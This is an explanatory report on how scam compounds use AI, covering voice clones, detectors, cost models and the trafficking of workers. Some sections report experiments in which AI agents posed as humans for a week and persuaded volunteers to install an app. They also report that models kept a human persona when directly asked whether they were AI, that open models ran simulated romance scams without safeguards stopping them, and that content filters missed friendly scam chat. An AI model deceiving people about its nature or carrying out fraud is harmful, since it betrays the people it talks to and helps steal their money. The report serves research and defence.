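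The best evidence that scammers use cloned voices and swapped faces comes from insiders. Gressel and colleagues classed synthetic media, like translation, as routine, meaning that at least 75% of the insiders they asked about AI reported it. Their main example was a brief "verification" call with a face swap. But the category covers faces, voices and other generated media, including material that keeps a persona consistent across platforms, so the share who had seen face-swapped calls could be lower. They also describe video calls as rare, so a company can use a tool routinely without using it in most of its conversations.

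Police in Phnom Penh have also found AI software used to manipulate images, which they displayed after an operation against scam centres in the city. A photograph published with Le's article shows journalists testing it at the city's police headquarters on 22 September 2026. This physical evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it doesn't establish whom the software was used to deceive or whether it worked on live video.

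Even so, companies still hire people for the job. In late October 2026 a recruiter on Telegram advertised a modelling job in Pakistan, working from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. for $4,000 to $5,000 a month. The same recruiter wanted a "real model" in Vietnam for "European love stories" and another from South Asia to work in Malaysia. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has reviewed thousands of scam job advertisements, told Le that such posts typically seek attractive women for video calls in romance scams.

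One month of that pay would cover what Ngo Minh Hieu estimates it costs to start a 15-person operation in Vietnam. A company would be unlikely to pay so much if cheap software did the job equally well. A model can talk for an hour, turn her head and wave when asked. She may also use face-swap software to play several personas, so an advertisement for a model does not prove that the calls are free of AI. Companies may use software for short checks and people for longer or more valuable calls, which would be consistent with both the advertisements and the interviews, but neither source shows how companies divide the work.

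### Where the 1,530% figure comes from

Articles about scams in Asia often repeat the claim that deepfake fraud rose by more than 1,500% in a year. The figure comes from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, whose *APAC Deepfake Incidents Surge 1530% in the Past Year* (2023) reported a 1,530% rise in deepfake cases in the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2023.

A rise of 1,530% means about 16 times as many cases, but the announcement gives no starting number for its headline figure. Cases could have grown from 10 to 163 or from 10,000 to 163,000. The starting number was plausibly low, since face-swap tools were less common in 2022.

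Sumsub's customers are businesses that ask new users to prove who they are, often by showing an identity document and their face to a camera. Sumsub describes the figures in its 2025–2026 report as internal verification and user activity data from places where its platform has significant activity. A deepfake in this data is normally an attempt to fool a company's identity check, not a scam call to a victim. The count can also rise because Sumsub gains customers, enters a riskier industry or improves its detector, and it leaves out every fake that passes the check.

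Fake faces at identity checks are a concern because scammers can use them to open mule accounts. In June 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of India's Ministry of Home Affairs, warned banks and financial technology companies about deepfake fraud and urged them to strengthen customer verification (The New Indian Express, *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs*, 2026). Sumsub's numbers are relevant to this problem, but they don't measure how many scam victims saw or heard a deepfake.

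Sumsub (2024) later reported a smaller increase in Asia-Pacific deepfake fraud, 194% in 2024, and put deepfakes at 7% of all fraud attempts. Its *Fraud Surges in APAC's Fastest-Growing Industries* (2025) gave another increase of 1,500%, but for Singapore alone. This figure is easy to confuse with the regional one.

A widely quoted UN number has similar limits. UNODC (2024) found that mentions of deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups in Southeast Asia rose by more than 600% on the online platforms it monitored in the first half of 2024. Mentions include sellers' advertisements, and one seller can post the same offer hundreds of times. The rise is decent evidence of a growing market for the tools, but it does not measure how many customers bought them or how many people lost money as a result.

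### Whether listeners can tell

Whether a cloned voice sounds like the person and whether it sounds like a machine are separate questions in experiments. The first matters more when a caller claims to be a relative.

Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking. The median listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in 83% of trials, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for recordings of two people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

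*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) ran a larger test, with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 American public figures. When listeners compared a genuine recording with a clone of the same voice, they said they had heard two people 41% of the time. They said the same 31% of the time when both recordings were genuine but came from different occasions. Cloning therefore raised the rate by only ten percentage points, so the 41% shows less protection than a comparison with the earlier study suggests. People's voices vary from day to day, and a listener who rejected every voice that sounded slightly wrong would also reject many calls from real relatives.

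Knowing the speaker does not guarantee that a listener will detect a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a test in which students correctly recognised a clone of their professor only 37% of the time. Many of the other experiments it cites found accuracy between 60% and 80%, and native speakers had an advantage in their own language. Practice may help somewhat, but hearing examples beforehand improved results only slightly in a large experiment with English and Mandarin speech, cited in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

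Scam scripts may make it harder to tell AI voices from human ones. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 openings of scam calls to 22 people, who labelled only 37.5% correctly. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They treated pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had put all three into both the AI and the human clips. The sample was small, and with only two human speakers, the result could partly reflect how those two people read their lines. The AI voices were stock voices, not clones of anyone.

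Heiding and colleagues found that the caller's persuasiveness best predicted whether people would comply. Advice to listen for a robotic voice therefore has limited value, because many people can't tell a synthetic voice from a human one, and listening for one wouldn't expose a convincing human caller.

### Automatic detectors

Software can pick up traces that people miss, but phone networks remove some of those traces when they compress sound. Researchers often compare detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same share of fake voices as it wrongly flags of real ones. Guessing gives 50%. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, found that one detector's rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test recordings had gone through telephone or online compression.

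The most realistic test is Microsoft's, described in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025). Eighty people in several countries role-played real and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre, using voice-generation tools of their choice. With detectors set to raise a false alarm on 1% of genuine calls, the researchers' preferred system caught 88.2% of the fake voices fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. Training on realistic phone audio could improve results more than switching to a much larger model.

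Those are good results, but when fakes are rare, a 1% false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them with a cloned voice fed directly into the phone. The system would catch about 88 fakes and flag roughly 1,000 genuine customers. That might be acceptable if an alarm only leads to another security question, but not if it blocks the account.

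Detectors trained on English can perform poorly on Indian languages. In *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested a detector whose equal error rate was 10% on English and found that it rose to 40% on recordings in 12 Indian languages. When they trained the same detector on the Indian recordings, the rate fell to about 12%, so the main problem was the training data rather than the languages themselves. Their own model, SATYAM, had a rate of 3.3%, and 7.4% on noisy recordings made with unfamiliar software.

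The fakes in that study were real speech that the researchers had compressed and rebuilt with AI, not new sentences generated in a fully cloned voice, so error rates on actual scam calls could differ considerably. Indian-accented English also needs its own data. Models trained on existing collections struggled in South Asian settings, so Kumar, Verma and More (2025) collected 27 hours of real and fake speech from 50 Indian speakers for *IndieFake Dataset*. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) offers an initial benchmark for Southeast Asian languages.

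A bank can run a detector on its own phone lines, but most scam calls go to private phones. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection tools do not work during a call, and that monitoring every call would raise privacy problems.

### Calling back and code words

A person who hangs up and calls the relative or employer back on a number they already have does not need to judge the voice. Scammers can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but this does not normally redirect a new call to the real number. Calling back works equally well against a cloned voice, a swapped face and a human mimic.

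Scammers can defeat a check by phone if they stop the victim from making the call. The caller may claim that the relative's phone is broken, or insist that there is no time. In a digital arrest, the callers forbid the victim to contact anyone else. Someone who already knows that digital arrest does not exist in Indian law can hang up without checking anything. Anyone still in doubt should look up the police station's number themselves, because a number supplied by the caller will connect them to the gang.

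A family code word helps when the real person can't be reached. After experiencing the call, participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw a code word as the only immediate defence against a cloned relative, but the researchers did not measure how often one stops a fraud. The family has to agree on the word beforehand, remember it under stress and choose something a stranger could not guess from social media. They also have to refuse the request even if a sobbing caller claims to have forgotten the word. A real relative in an accident might forget it too, so a failed code word is a reason to call back rather than proof of fraud.

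Neither defence works against an invented persona. The victim of a romance scam has only the number the scammer provided, so calling it reaches the same scam company. Asking the persona to wave a hand in front of their face might expose a poor face swap, but a real person hired to appear on video calls would pass the test.

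## Whether chatbots can replace scam workers

The woman in a romance scam is already invented, so a chatbot could in principle replace the worker who writes her messages. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed knew chatbots as writing aids. None had seen one handle the trust-building stage alone, so the researchers tested whether one could.

### Seven days on WhatsApp

Researchers recruited volunteers from the lead researcher's university and its networks for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, by text only, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and GPT-4o (2024). The volunteers believed that both were people. Both partners followed a similar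 plan for the week, based on real scam playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment app in a real scam. Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed the agent's app and about four (18%) installed the human partner's. In questionnaires, the volunteers also rated the agent higher on overall trust (p = 0.007). The agent's lead was clearest on emotional trust and the feeling of connection. Its leads on reliability and on trust in online conversation could be due to chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085).

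Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent. Several praised it as a listener, and one called the conversations "almost addictive". The agent made mistakes that might have revealed it was an AI, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself again, but volunteers accepted a casual excuse. A few briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of those decided their partner was human.

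When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. They attributed this to hindsight. The volunteers may also have noticed differences during the week but had no reason to act on them. A real victim has only one partner and is not told that an AI is involved.

### What 22 volunteers can show

The app result is less certain than the trust result because it rests on so few people. Its statistical significance also depends on how many of them installed both apps. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's, a standard test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03. With any less overlap, the p-value rises above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it reaches 0.18 if nobody installed both.

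The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The agent's persona claimed to have helped improve the app, so trying it was a favour to a friend. Some volunteers may have had more use for one app than the other. Swapping the apps for half of the group would have removed this doubt.

University staff are a poor substitute for scam workers. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the staff in their study lacked months of practice in manipulation and the desperation of people working under threat. A scam worker on a twelve-hour shift would probably also have written more than the staff did, which might have narrowed the gap.

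Ten of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew for lack of time or interest. The 22 who stayed were probably more receptive than average, since scam companies also lose people like those ten early on. They had also agreed to chat every day, and both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. An app from someone on a university project seems safer than one from a stranger. This introduction can't explain why the agent did better, but it probably raised both percentages.

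Other features of the experiment may understate the danger. Most of the volunteers had university degrees and were probably more comfortable online than many scam victims. Real scammers also have months to build trust, and they can now use newer models.

Later accounts often omit these limits. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reported the result under a headline that described bots as 2.5 times as effective as humans. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI and social engineering, treats it as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators. But no scam operator took part in the experiment, and nobody lost money. It is good evidence that an AI agent can hold a stranger's interest for a week and win enough trust to be granted a small favour, at least as well as a briefly trained person can.

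### Other tests of AI-run fraud

Researchers can't ethically steal from volunteers, so every experiment leaves out some part of a real scam. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) tested whether agents could carry out the steps of phone scams, such as taking over a victim's account and moving the money. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts overall. A cryptocurrency theft worked 40% of the time, took about two minutes and cost 12 cents. For many of the scams, transcription errors caused most failures, and better software can reduce them.

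*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of romance scams run by AI agents in a simulated online environment. Very small models were not capable enough to run the scam alone, and safeguards prevented the leading models from running it. Mid-sized open models, which anyone can download, were capable enough, and safeguards did not stop them. They cut the cost of the scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

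| Experiment | Who dealt with the AI | Main result | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 volunteers, for a week | 46% installed the agent's app | Whether they would have paid |
| Heiding and colleagues | 4,100 adults who heard or read scam calls to an imaginary victim | Up to 36% said they would or might comply | What they would do on a real call |
| *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* | No real victims | Agents completed 36% of attempts | Whether the calls would deceive anyone |
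| Francis and colleagues | A simulated environment | Open models cut costs by over 90% | How real people would respond |

The percentages are not comparable because installing an app, imagining a phone call and completing a series of steps are different things. Together, the studies make it likely that current models can do most of the writing in a romance scam, but they do not show how many people would send an AI agent their savings.

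### Why filters miss friendly conversation

Gressel and colleagues also tested three content filters that AI companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They had a model write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations for the test, to avoid sending real victims' messages to outside companies. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations.

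The researchers report that the filters detected none of the scams. Llama Guard flagged 2% of conversations, Perspective 1.6% and OpenAI's tool 18.8%, but when the researchers read the flagged messages, they found that every flag was a mistake. One filter classified a warm joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. A week of chat contains hundreds of messages, which gives a filter many chances to make such errors.

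Llama Guard did much better on cruder frauds, which contain threats or demands for money. It flagged 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid. OpenAI's tool and Perspective flagged none of either kind, because their makers designed them to find abusive language rather than fraud. The 0% is therefore a fair warning to developers who rely on these filters, but it doesn't cover the other methods available to AI companies. OpenAI, for example, has caught scam groups by investigating accounts and following leads from other companies.

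Friendly chat is hard to flag because nothing in it is wrong by itself. Asking whether someone has eaten lunch is suspicious only if the same persona later recommends an investment. Gressel and colleagues propose software that checks whole conversations for patterns, such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money. But if a human specialist takes over for the Sinker stage, the AI company never sees the talk of money. The bank sees the payment but not the weeks of affection before it, and on an encrypted app the platform can't read any of the conversation.

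Requiring a chatbot to admit that it is an AI would help victims more directly, but in early 2025 this safeguard was easy to defeat. Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five questions about whether they were AI, 20 times each, and none of the models dropped its human persona. They suggest that people test a chat partner with tasks that humans do better, such as certain counting puzzles. Newer models may pass such a test, and a scam company could have a worker answer it.

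Francis and colleagues found that the safeguards of leading models held, which suggests that the companies have made progress since then. The task may also explain part of the difference, because a friendly conversation contains much less that would trigger a refusal than a complete scam does.

### Scams that agents ran in 2026

At least one operation has gone much further than the insiders described. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers malicious uses of the company's Claude models, mentions a network of fake dating apps. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, the operation was based in China and used AI to help build more than 20 apps, which it filled with over 4,700 AI personas. In two weeks, these personas interacted with at least 25,000 people and generated about 2.36 million messages.

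That is about 94 messages per person. A worker who sent a message every 30 seconds for twelve hours would send 1,440 a day, so the same volume would take about 117 workers, or half as many if the total includes the users' own messages. According to iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026), a human joined a conversation only briefly, to make the persona seem authentic.

The case is good evidence that chatbots can do the work of the Line on a large scale, but the fraud was simpler than romance-baiting. *AI has officially entered the dating scam business* (El Khyat, 2026) describes what appears to be the same network and reports that users bought virtual coins to keep chatting. The operators could therefore earn money from the conversation itself, without a fake exchange or a specialist to talk people into large deposits. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they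 were notable and novel, not because they were typical.

The fake dating agency in Cambodia, which used a chatbot for some of its replies, was more like the compounds' usual business. Reuters reported that OpenAI estimated the agency probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

Other groups, including the one in the Thanh Hoa hotel, still relied on people. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the Poipet network, whose members used dating personas to build trust before offering investments in cryptocurrency or gold. The network also kept lists of workers' debts and fines, which a company run by chatbots would not have needed.

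### When a chatbot is cheaper than a worker

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. They said this in late 2024 and 2025. Whether it still holds depends on four quantities: the monthly cost of running a model for one conversation (m), the cost of supervising that conversation (s), the monthly cost of a worker (w) and the number of conversations the worker can keep going (n). Automation is cheaper when

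m + s < w / n

The release fee paid by Koorimannil, the trafficked worker from Kerala, gives a rough estimate of w. His company let him go for about $5,300, so it presumably expected to replace him for no more than that. Spread over an assumed year of work, that is about $440 a month. Adding an assumed $200 a month for food, a bed, guards and supervision brings w to about $640. Koorimannil told the Associated Press that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, so n could be 100. Many of those chats were probably short, and a worker carrying on several romance scams at once might manage only 20.

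The estimate for the model assumes that the persona and the victim exchange 50 messages a day, the upper end of the range in the conversations written for the filter tests. The model writes the persona's half, which is 750 messages a month. AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word. If the model reads 4,000 tokens of earlier conversation before writing each 100-token message, it reads 3 million tokens a month and writes 75,000.

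The prices are also assumptions: $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for a leading commercial model, and $0.50 and $2 for a mid-sized open one. Assuming a supervisor paid $1,500 a month can watch 1,000 conversations, supervision adds $1.50 to the cost of each.

| Who writes the messages | Monthly cost per conversation |
|---|---|
| Worker with 20 conversations | $32.00 |
| Commercial model | $11.63 |
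| Worker with 100 conversations | $6.40 |
| Mid-sized open model | $3.15 |
| Worker with 100 conversations whose release fee repays the cost of recruitment | $2.00 |

At these prices, the commercial model is cheaper than a worker who handles fewer than about 55 conversations, and the open model is cheaper than one who handles fewer than about 200. Both the insiders and Francis and colleagues could therefore be right, since a busy trafficked worker costs less than the commercial model, while the open model costs about 90% less than a worker with 20 conversations.

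AI can also give a company more reason to keep its workers. Software that translates and drafts replies lets each worker handle more conversations, which lowers the labour cost of each one.

The last row of the table shows how forced labour can cost less than even a cheap model. A company that charges workers for their release gets back some or all of what it paid for them, and fines and invented debts can bring in more. The example assumes the release fee covers the whole cost of recruitment, which won't always be true.

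The formula leaves out some costs of both chatbots and human workers. A company that automates needs technical staff, and it may lose its accounts if an AI company or messaging platform detects them. But it needs fewer beds and guards, and it has fewer workers whom police could free or interview as witnesses. Raids also raise the cost of human labour, which a monthly average doesn't capture, since one raid can stop the work of hundreds of people.

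### What AI does to the takings

A company also has to consider how much money each method brings in. Its expected takings are

contacts × reply rate × conversion rate × loss per victim

where the conversion rate is the share of people who reply and later pay. Koorimannil's 50,000 targets in a month can serve as the number of contacts. For the loss, Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026) gives an Australian average of just over A$8,500 in 2025. If 2% of the targets reply and 0.5% of those pay, both of which are assumptions, the company has 1,000 conversations and five victims, and takes A$42,500.

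Each conversation is then worth A$42.50 on average. If an agent raised the conversion rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the company would gain A$8.50 per conversation, and if the rate fell to 0.4%, it would lose the same amount. Either change is larger than the $3.25 the company would save by replacing a worker who handles 100 conversations with an open model. A manager who suspects that chatbots are slightly worse at winning trust therefore has good reason to keep the workers.

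AI clearly helps scam companies contact more people. Translation lets the same worker target more countries, and the dating-app network kept up conversations with at least 25,000 people. But revenue grows more slowly than the number of contacts, because a company that has already approached the most promising people has to try others who are less likely to reply or pay.

There is much less evidence on the reply rate. Some teams use models to vary their opening messages, which may help them get past spam filters, but nobody has shown how much this raises the share of people who answer. The best evidence on the conversion rate is the app request in the week-long experiment, but installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending money.

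It is even harder to tell whether AI raises the loss per victim. The average loss in Australia rose about 6% in 2025, from A$8,000, and KSL reports that American romance-scam losses rose 38% last year to nearly $1 billion. The American figure is a total, so it could have risen because there were more victims or because more of them reported the crime. Neither figure separates scams that used AI from those that didn't.

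Hoodline (2026) cites a finding by the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis that AI-enabled scam operations take in about 4.5 times as much per operation as traditional ones. This figure compares total takings, which depend on more than AI. Large operations can more easily afford AI tools, and they also have more workers, better laundering and more contacts. If an operation with 300 staff uses AI and a team of five does not, part of the difference in their takings comes from size. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar operations, or follow the same ones before and after they adopted it.

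### Who would still have a job

Gressel and colleagues expect companies to automate the Hook and the Line, the stages that occupied 87% of the staff in the division they mapped. They expect this mainly because access to models is getting cheaper, companies will copy rivals that profit from automation, and raids make it riskier to keep hundreds of workers in one building. In the year before they wrote, they had already seen more automation of first contact and the early part of the Line.

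They predict that people will keep control of the Sinker. Insiders described it as too important to hand to software, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. A specialist has to improvise when the victim hesitates, and also manages the fake platform and the laundering. Yet the same paper says that falling costs will ultimately make it possible to automate the whole scam. Ling Li, who co-wrote the paper, told Ang (2025), in *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes*, that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some scam centres, and that language models may eventually take over the later steps too.

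For now, large companies seem more likely to keep a human Sinker than to automate the role. If this specialist's time costs A$500 per victim, that is about 6% of the average Australian loss, and a much smaller share of the six-figure sums that some romance-baiting victims lose. The company would save little by automating the work and could lose a great deal if the agent made a mistake. A small team may not be able to afford a specialist. It could let an agent run the whole scam and accept a lower success rate, particularly in frauds such as the dating apps, where each payment is small.

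Automation would not necessarily free the people now in the compounds. Stephanie Baroud, a criminal intelligence analyst at Interpol, told Ang that trafficking networks would find other uses for the routes and contacts they have. Li worries that governments will lose interest in scam centres once fewer of their own citizens are held there. Police would also have fewer former workers to tell them how a company operates.

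## Trafficked workers and trafficking investigations

Former workers are the main source on how people get into scam compounds and what happens inside. Indian investigators debriefed 15 citizens who came home from Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar in 2023 and 2024. The findings appear in *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking* (Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, an organisation of governments in the region. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), relies mainly on remote interviews with 19 survivors from ten countries. It also uses other survivors' statements and interviews with police, academics and charities. Both samples are small, and neither includes anyone still held in a compound, but the accounts agree closely on the order of events.

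### From a job offer to a compound

Trafficking usually starts with an offer of work in customer service or IT. Agents promised the 15 Indians 50,000 to 70,000 rupees a month, roughly $560 to $780. Four of them found the job through social media and eleven through people they knew. Similarly, in the OHCHR interviews, seven of the 19 survivors knew and trusted their recruiter, and another seven first heard of the job from someone they trusted. One Indian survivor's recruiter was a friend of five years from his village, who video-called him to show him the office. When nobody vouches for the job, recruiters may hold several rounds of interviews and test applicants' typing, as a real employer might.

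The agent then charges a fee. The 15 Indians paid about as much as they expected to earn in their first month. In *Need to safeguard the Telugu speaking youth who are trapped and trafficked*, a statement to India's parliament, Dharmapuri described agents who collect hundreds of thousands of rupees. Some families borrow the money, which makes it harder to back out. One family in the OHCHR interviews mortgaged its farm and pond and took out a bank loan to pay a recruiter $3,000.

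All 15 Indians travelled on tourist visas, and about 80% of the routes included a stop in Bangkok. Recruits bound for Myanmar go on to the Thai border town of Mae Sot, where agents take them across the border illegally, according to Prokerala's *Cyber slavery* (2026). In Cambodia, which issues visas on arrival, local taxis collect recruits at the airport. They are usually inside a compound within a day or two.

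Managers at scam companies take recruits' passports, often on the pretext of arranging visas. After two or three days of training, recruits work 12 to 16 hours a day towards a quota. Many see a written contract only at this point. One Bangladeshi man had to sign a contract that bound him for 18 months and required him to make $200,000 for the company. Companies also charge workers inflated sums for travel, lodging and training, and fine them for missing targets, so their debt can grow however hard they work.

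Five of the 15 Indians reported electric shocks, five reported confinement in a dark or isolated room, and five reported physical abuse. The case study calls these methods standardised, which is a strong claim when only a third of the group reported each method, although the debriefers may not have asked everyone the same questions. All 19 of OHCHR's survivors had suffered or witnessed treatment that the office regards as torture.

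Workers often have to pay or provide a replacement before they can leave. Survivors told OHCHR about release "bills" of $3,000 and $4,500 and a ransom demand of $30,000. Some traffickers made families watch their relatives being tortured on video calls. Prokerala's *CBI nabs key suspect over 'cyber slavery' and trafficking* (2026) describes at least four people from the Hisar area of Haryana whom an agent sent to compounds in 2025. To get home, some had to either pay a large sum or lure in a substitute.

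### Why estimates of the workforce vary

The usual figure of at least 300,000 workers has little support and probably comes from a 2024 report by the United States Institute of Peace. OHCHR's endnote cites one page of that report, along with statements by UN experts and Interpol that mention only "hundreds of thousands". UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, repeats the figure. Amerhauser and Goodwin also repeat it, but they apply it to people trafficked into compounds, whereas OHCHR applies it to the whole scam workforce. None of them made a separate count, so their agreement adds little evidence for the figure.

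Estimates also depend on what the researcher includes. Some cover only the Mekong countries and others the whole world, and counts of large compounds miss teams in rented flats. Annual totals vary with turnover too. If compounds have 300,000 places, 300,000 people pass through each year when the average stay is a year, and 600,000 when it is six months. The list of home countries has also grown, from 66 in OHCHR's February 2026 report to at least 80 countries and territories in UNODC's figures that July, which DVB (2026) reported.

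Governments often don't know how many of their citizens are in scam centres. In the upper house of India's parliament, a member asked whether nearly 30,000 Indians had yet to return from Southeast Asia, and the government replied that it did not know how many were stuck in scam centres (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Even an accurate count of people who hadn't returned would include some with ordinary jobs and some who had moved to a third country.

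Estimating how many workers are there by force is harder still, because the same workplace can combine wages with captivity. Andriyanto and colleagues describe a compound in the Philippines from which the authorities removed 2,724 people in mid-2024. Most workers earned 24,000 pesos a month, about $409, with free food and lodging, but they worked 12-hour days and could not leave. OHCHR maintains that recruiters deceived most workers about the job, the conditions or both. Amerhauser and Goodwin describe many workers as willing, which does not necessarily contradict OHCHR, because someone can agree to commit fraud without agreeing to be locked up and beaten. One man from Myanmar, who was in hiding for political reasons, learned that a job involved scams but took it because he had no other option.

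### Consent, coercion and punishment

Under the UN's trafficking protocol of 2000, trafficking of an adult has three elements: an act such as recruiting or transporting someone, a means such as force or deception, and the purpose of exploitation. All three are present when an agent takes a jobseeker to Mae Sot by lying about office work, so that a company can force the jobseeker to run scams. Lawyers call this kind of trafficking forced criminality, because the exploitation consists of making the victim commit crimes. The victim's consent is legally irrelevant if the trafficker used one of the means listed in the protocol.

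An Indian minister told parliament that Indians reach the scam centres "on their own volition" through fraudulent or unscrupulous agents, Scroll reports. Under the protocol, the agent's fraud matters more than the recruit's decision to travel.

Under the non-punishment principle, states should not prosecute trafficking victims for immigration offences or crimes they committed as a direct consequence of being trafficked. The anti-trafficking convention of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) contains the principle, and ASEAN guidelines from June 2025 apply it to serious crimes such as online scamming. India is not an ASEAN member. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) found that most anti-trafficking laws in the region still do not name forced criminality as an offence.

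Compound managers tell workers that they will face criminal charges if they leave, so a real risk of prosecution helps managers keep them there. It also gives potential witnesses a reason not to talk to the police. People who have lost their savings may still feel that not prosecuting these workers lets thieves go free.

It is difficult to decide which offences count as a direct consequence of trafficking. A worker who sends scam messages to avoid electric shocks clearly qualifies. A worker who recruits a friend as a substitute also acts under pressure, but creates a new victim. Someone who gets out and then recruits for commission has a much weaker claim. A court can distinguish these cases only if someone has established what happened to each person.

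### Screening after a raid or at an airport

Screening is mainly an individual interview, ideally with an independent interpreter. The officer needs to learn who recruited the person, what they promised, who held the passport and what happened to people who tried to leave. Phone messages, a contract or injuries can support the person's account. In Thailand, official recognition as a trafficking victim lifts immigration penalties, though OHCHR found that recognised victims often had to arrange and pay for their own trip home. People who are not recognised may face detention, fines for overstaying and a ban on returning.

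Screening can miss nearly all trafficking victims. According to US State Department figures cited by OHCHR, the authorities removed 6,364 people from the Golden Triangle economic zone in Laos between September 2022 and December 2024, and formally recognised 25 of them (0.4%) as trafficking victims. That share is implausibly low, even if most of the others had gone there willingly.

The number of people to interview is part of the problem. About 7,000 people left compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks in February 2025. If each interview takes two hours, 20 teams working eight hours a day would need about 88 working days to interview everyone. Interviews can also go wrong. During one rescue, a police translator told a survivor to write that nobody had been beaten. Charities in Thailand have helped 34 people who faced criminal charges after leaving scam centres. Some spent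 years in detention. A court in Chiang Rai cleared eight of the 34 in July 2025.

Screening can also fail when officials treat everyone from a compound as a victim and send recruiters home with the people they recruited. In February 2026 officers in Delhi arrested three men on their return from Cambodia, and India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) later charged them over a trafficking network. Delphine Schantz of UNODC told Tabla that there is "a bit of a thin distinction" between victims and people who learn criminal skills in a group and sell them afterwards. The same person can be both, so someone identified as a victim may still have committed crimes later.

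Checks at the departure airport could prevent the harm, but officers there have less evidence to work with. A recruit with a tourist visa looks like any other tourist and usually believes the job is real. Someone ushered one survivor through immigration despite the emigration restriction in his passport. Written warnings are easy to ignore. A Chinese survivor signed one about trafficking in Myanmar, Cambodia and Thailand without reading it. Tighter rules on tourist visas have pushed some recruits onto more dangerous routes.

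India questions people when they come home. In the 15 debriefings, officers prioritized gathering intelligence over bringing criminal charges. This is consistent with the non-punishment principle, but it is little evidence of how the thousands of other returnees were treated. The German broadcaster DW quotes an Indian minister as saying that the government had recommended prosecution in certain cases for people "involved in this", which could mean recruiters, returned workers or both.

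### Repatriations and cases against Indian recruiters

India brought home 6,998 people from scam centres in the three main countries between 2022 and 2025. Millennium Post's *Alarm* gives the government's figures by year.

| Year | Cambodia | Laos | Myanmar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 44 | 74 | 338 | 456 |
| 2023 | 207 | 244 | 89 | 540 |
| 2024 | 982 | 558 | 147 | 1,687 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 1,421 | 1,594 | 4,315 |
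| All four years | 2,533 | 2,297 | 2,168 | 6,998 |

How many people get out depends on raids and diplomatic pressure, so the increase in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that traffickers recruited more people that year. In March 2025 alone, 549 Indians came home after a crackdown on the Thai-Myanmar border, according to DW.

The government calls these people rescued, but The Wire reports almost identical official figures for deportations from Myanmar, 147 in 2024 and 1,591 in 2025, so the two sets of records probably cover nearly all the same people. If so, they are recorded as trafficking victims in one set and as foreigners expelled by Myanmar in the other.

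Evidence from returnees has helped Indian agencies pursue the agents who recruited them. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), a federal police agency, opened a case in December 2025 against a network that supplied compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia. It searched eight locations in four states and arrested three people in May and June 2026. One suspect allegedly managed sub-agents across India from an office inside a compound, and the compound's operators paid him in cryptocurrency. In August the CBI arrested a fourth person, the agent accused of sending people from the Hisar area. Singh (2026), in *CBI nets key trafficker feeding Indians into Southeast Asia’s cyber slavery camps*, reports that the agent's phones linked him to recruiters abroad, and that the network advertised on Instagram and arranged the details on Telegram.

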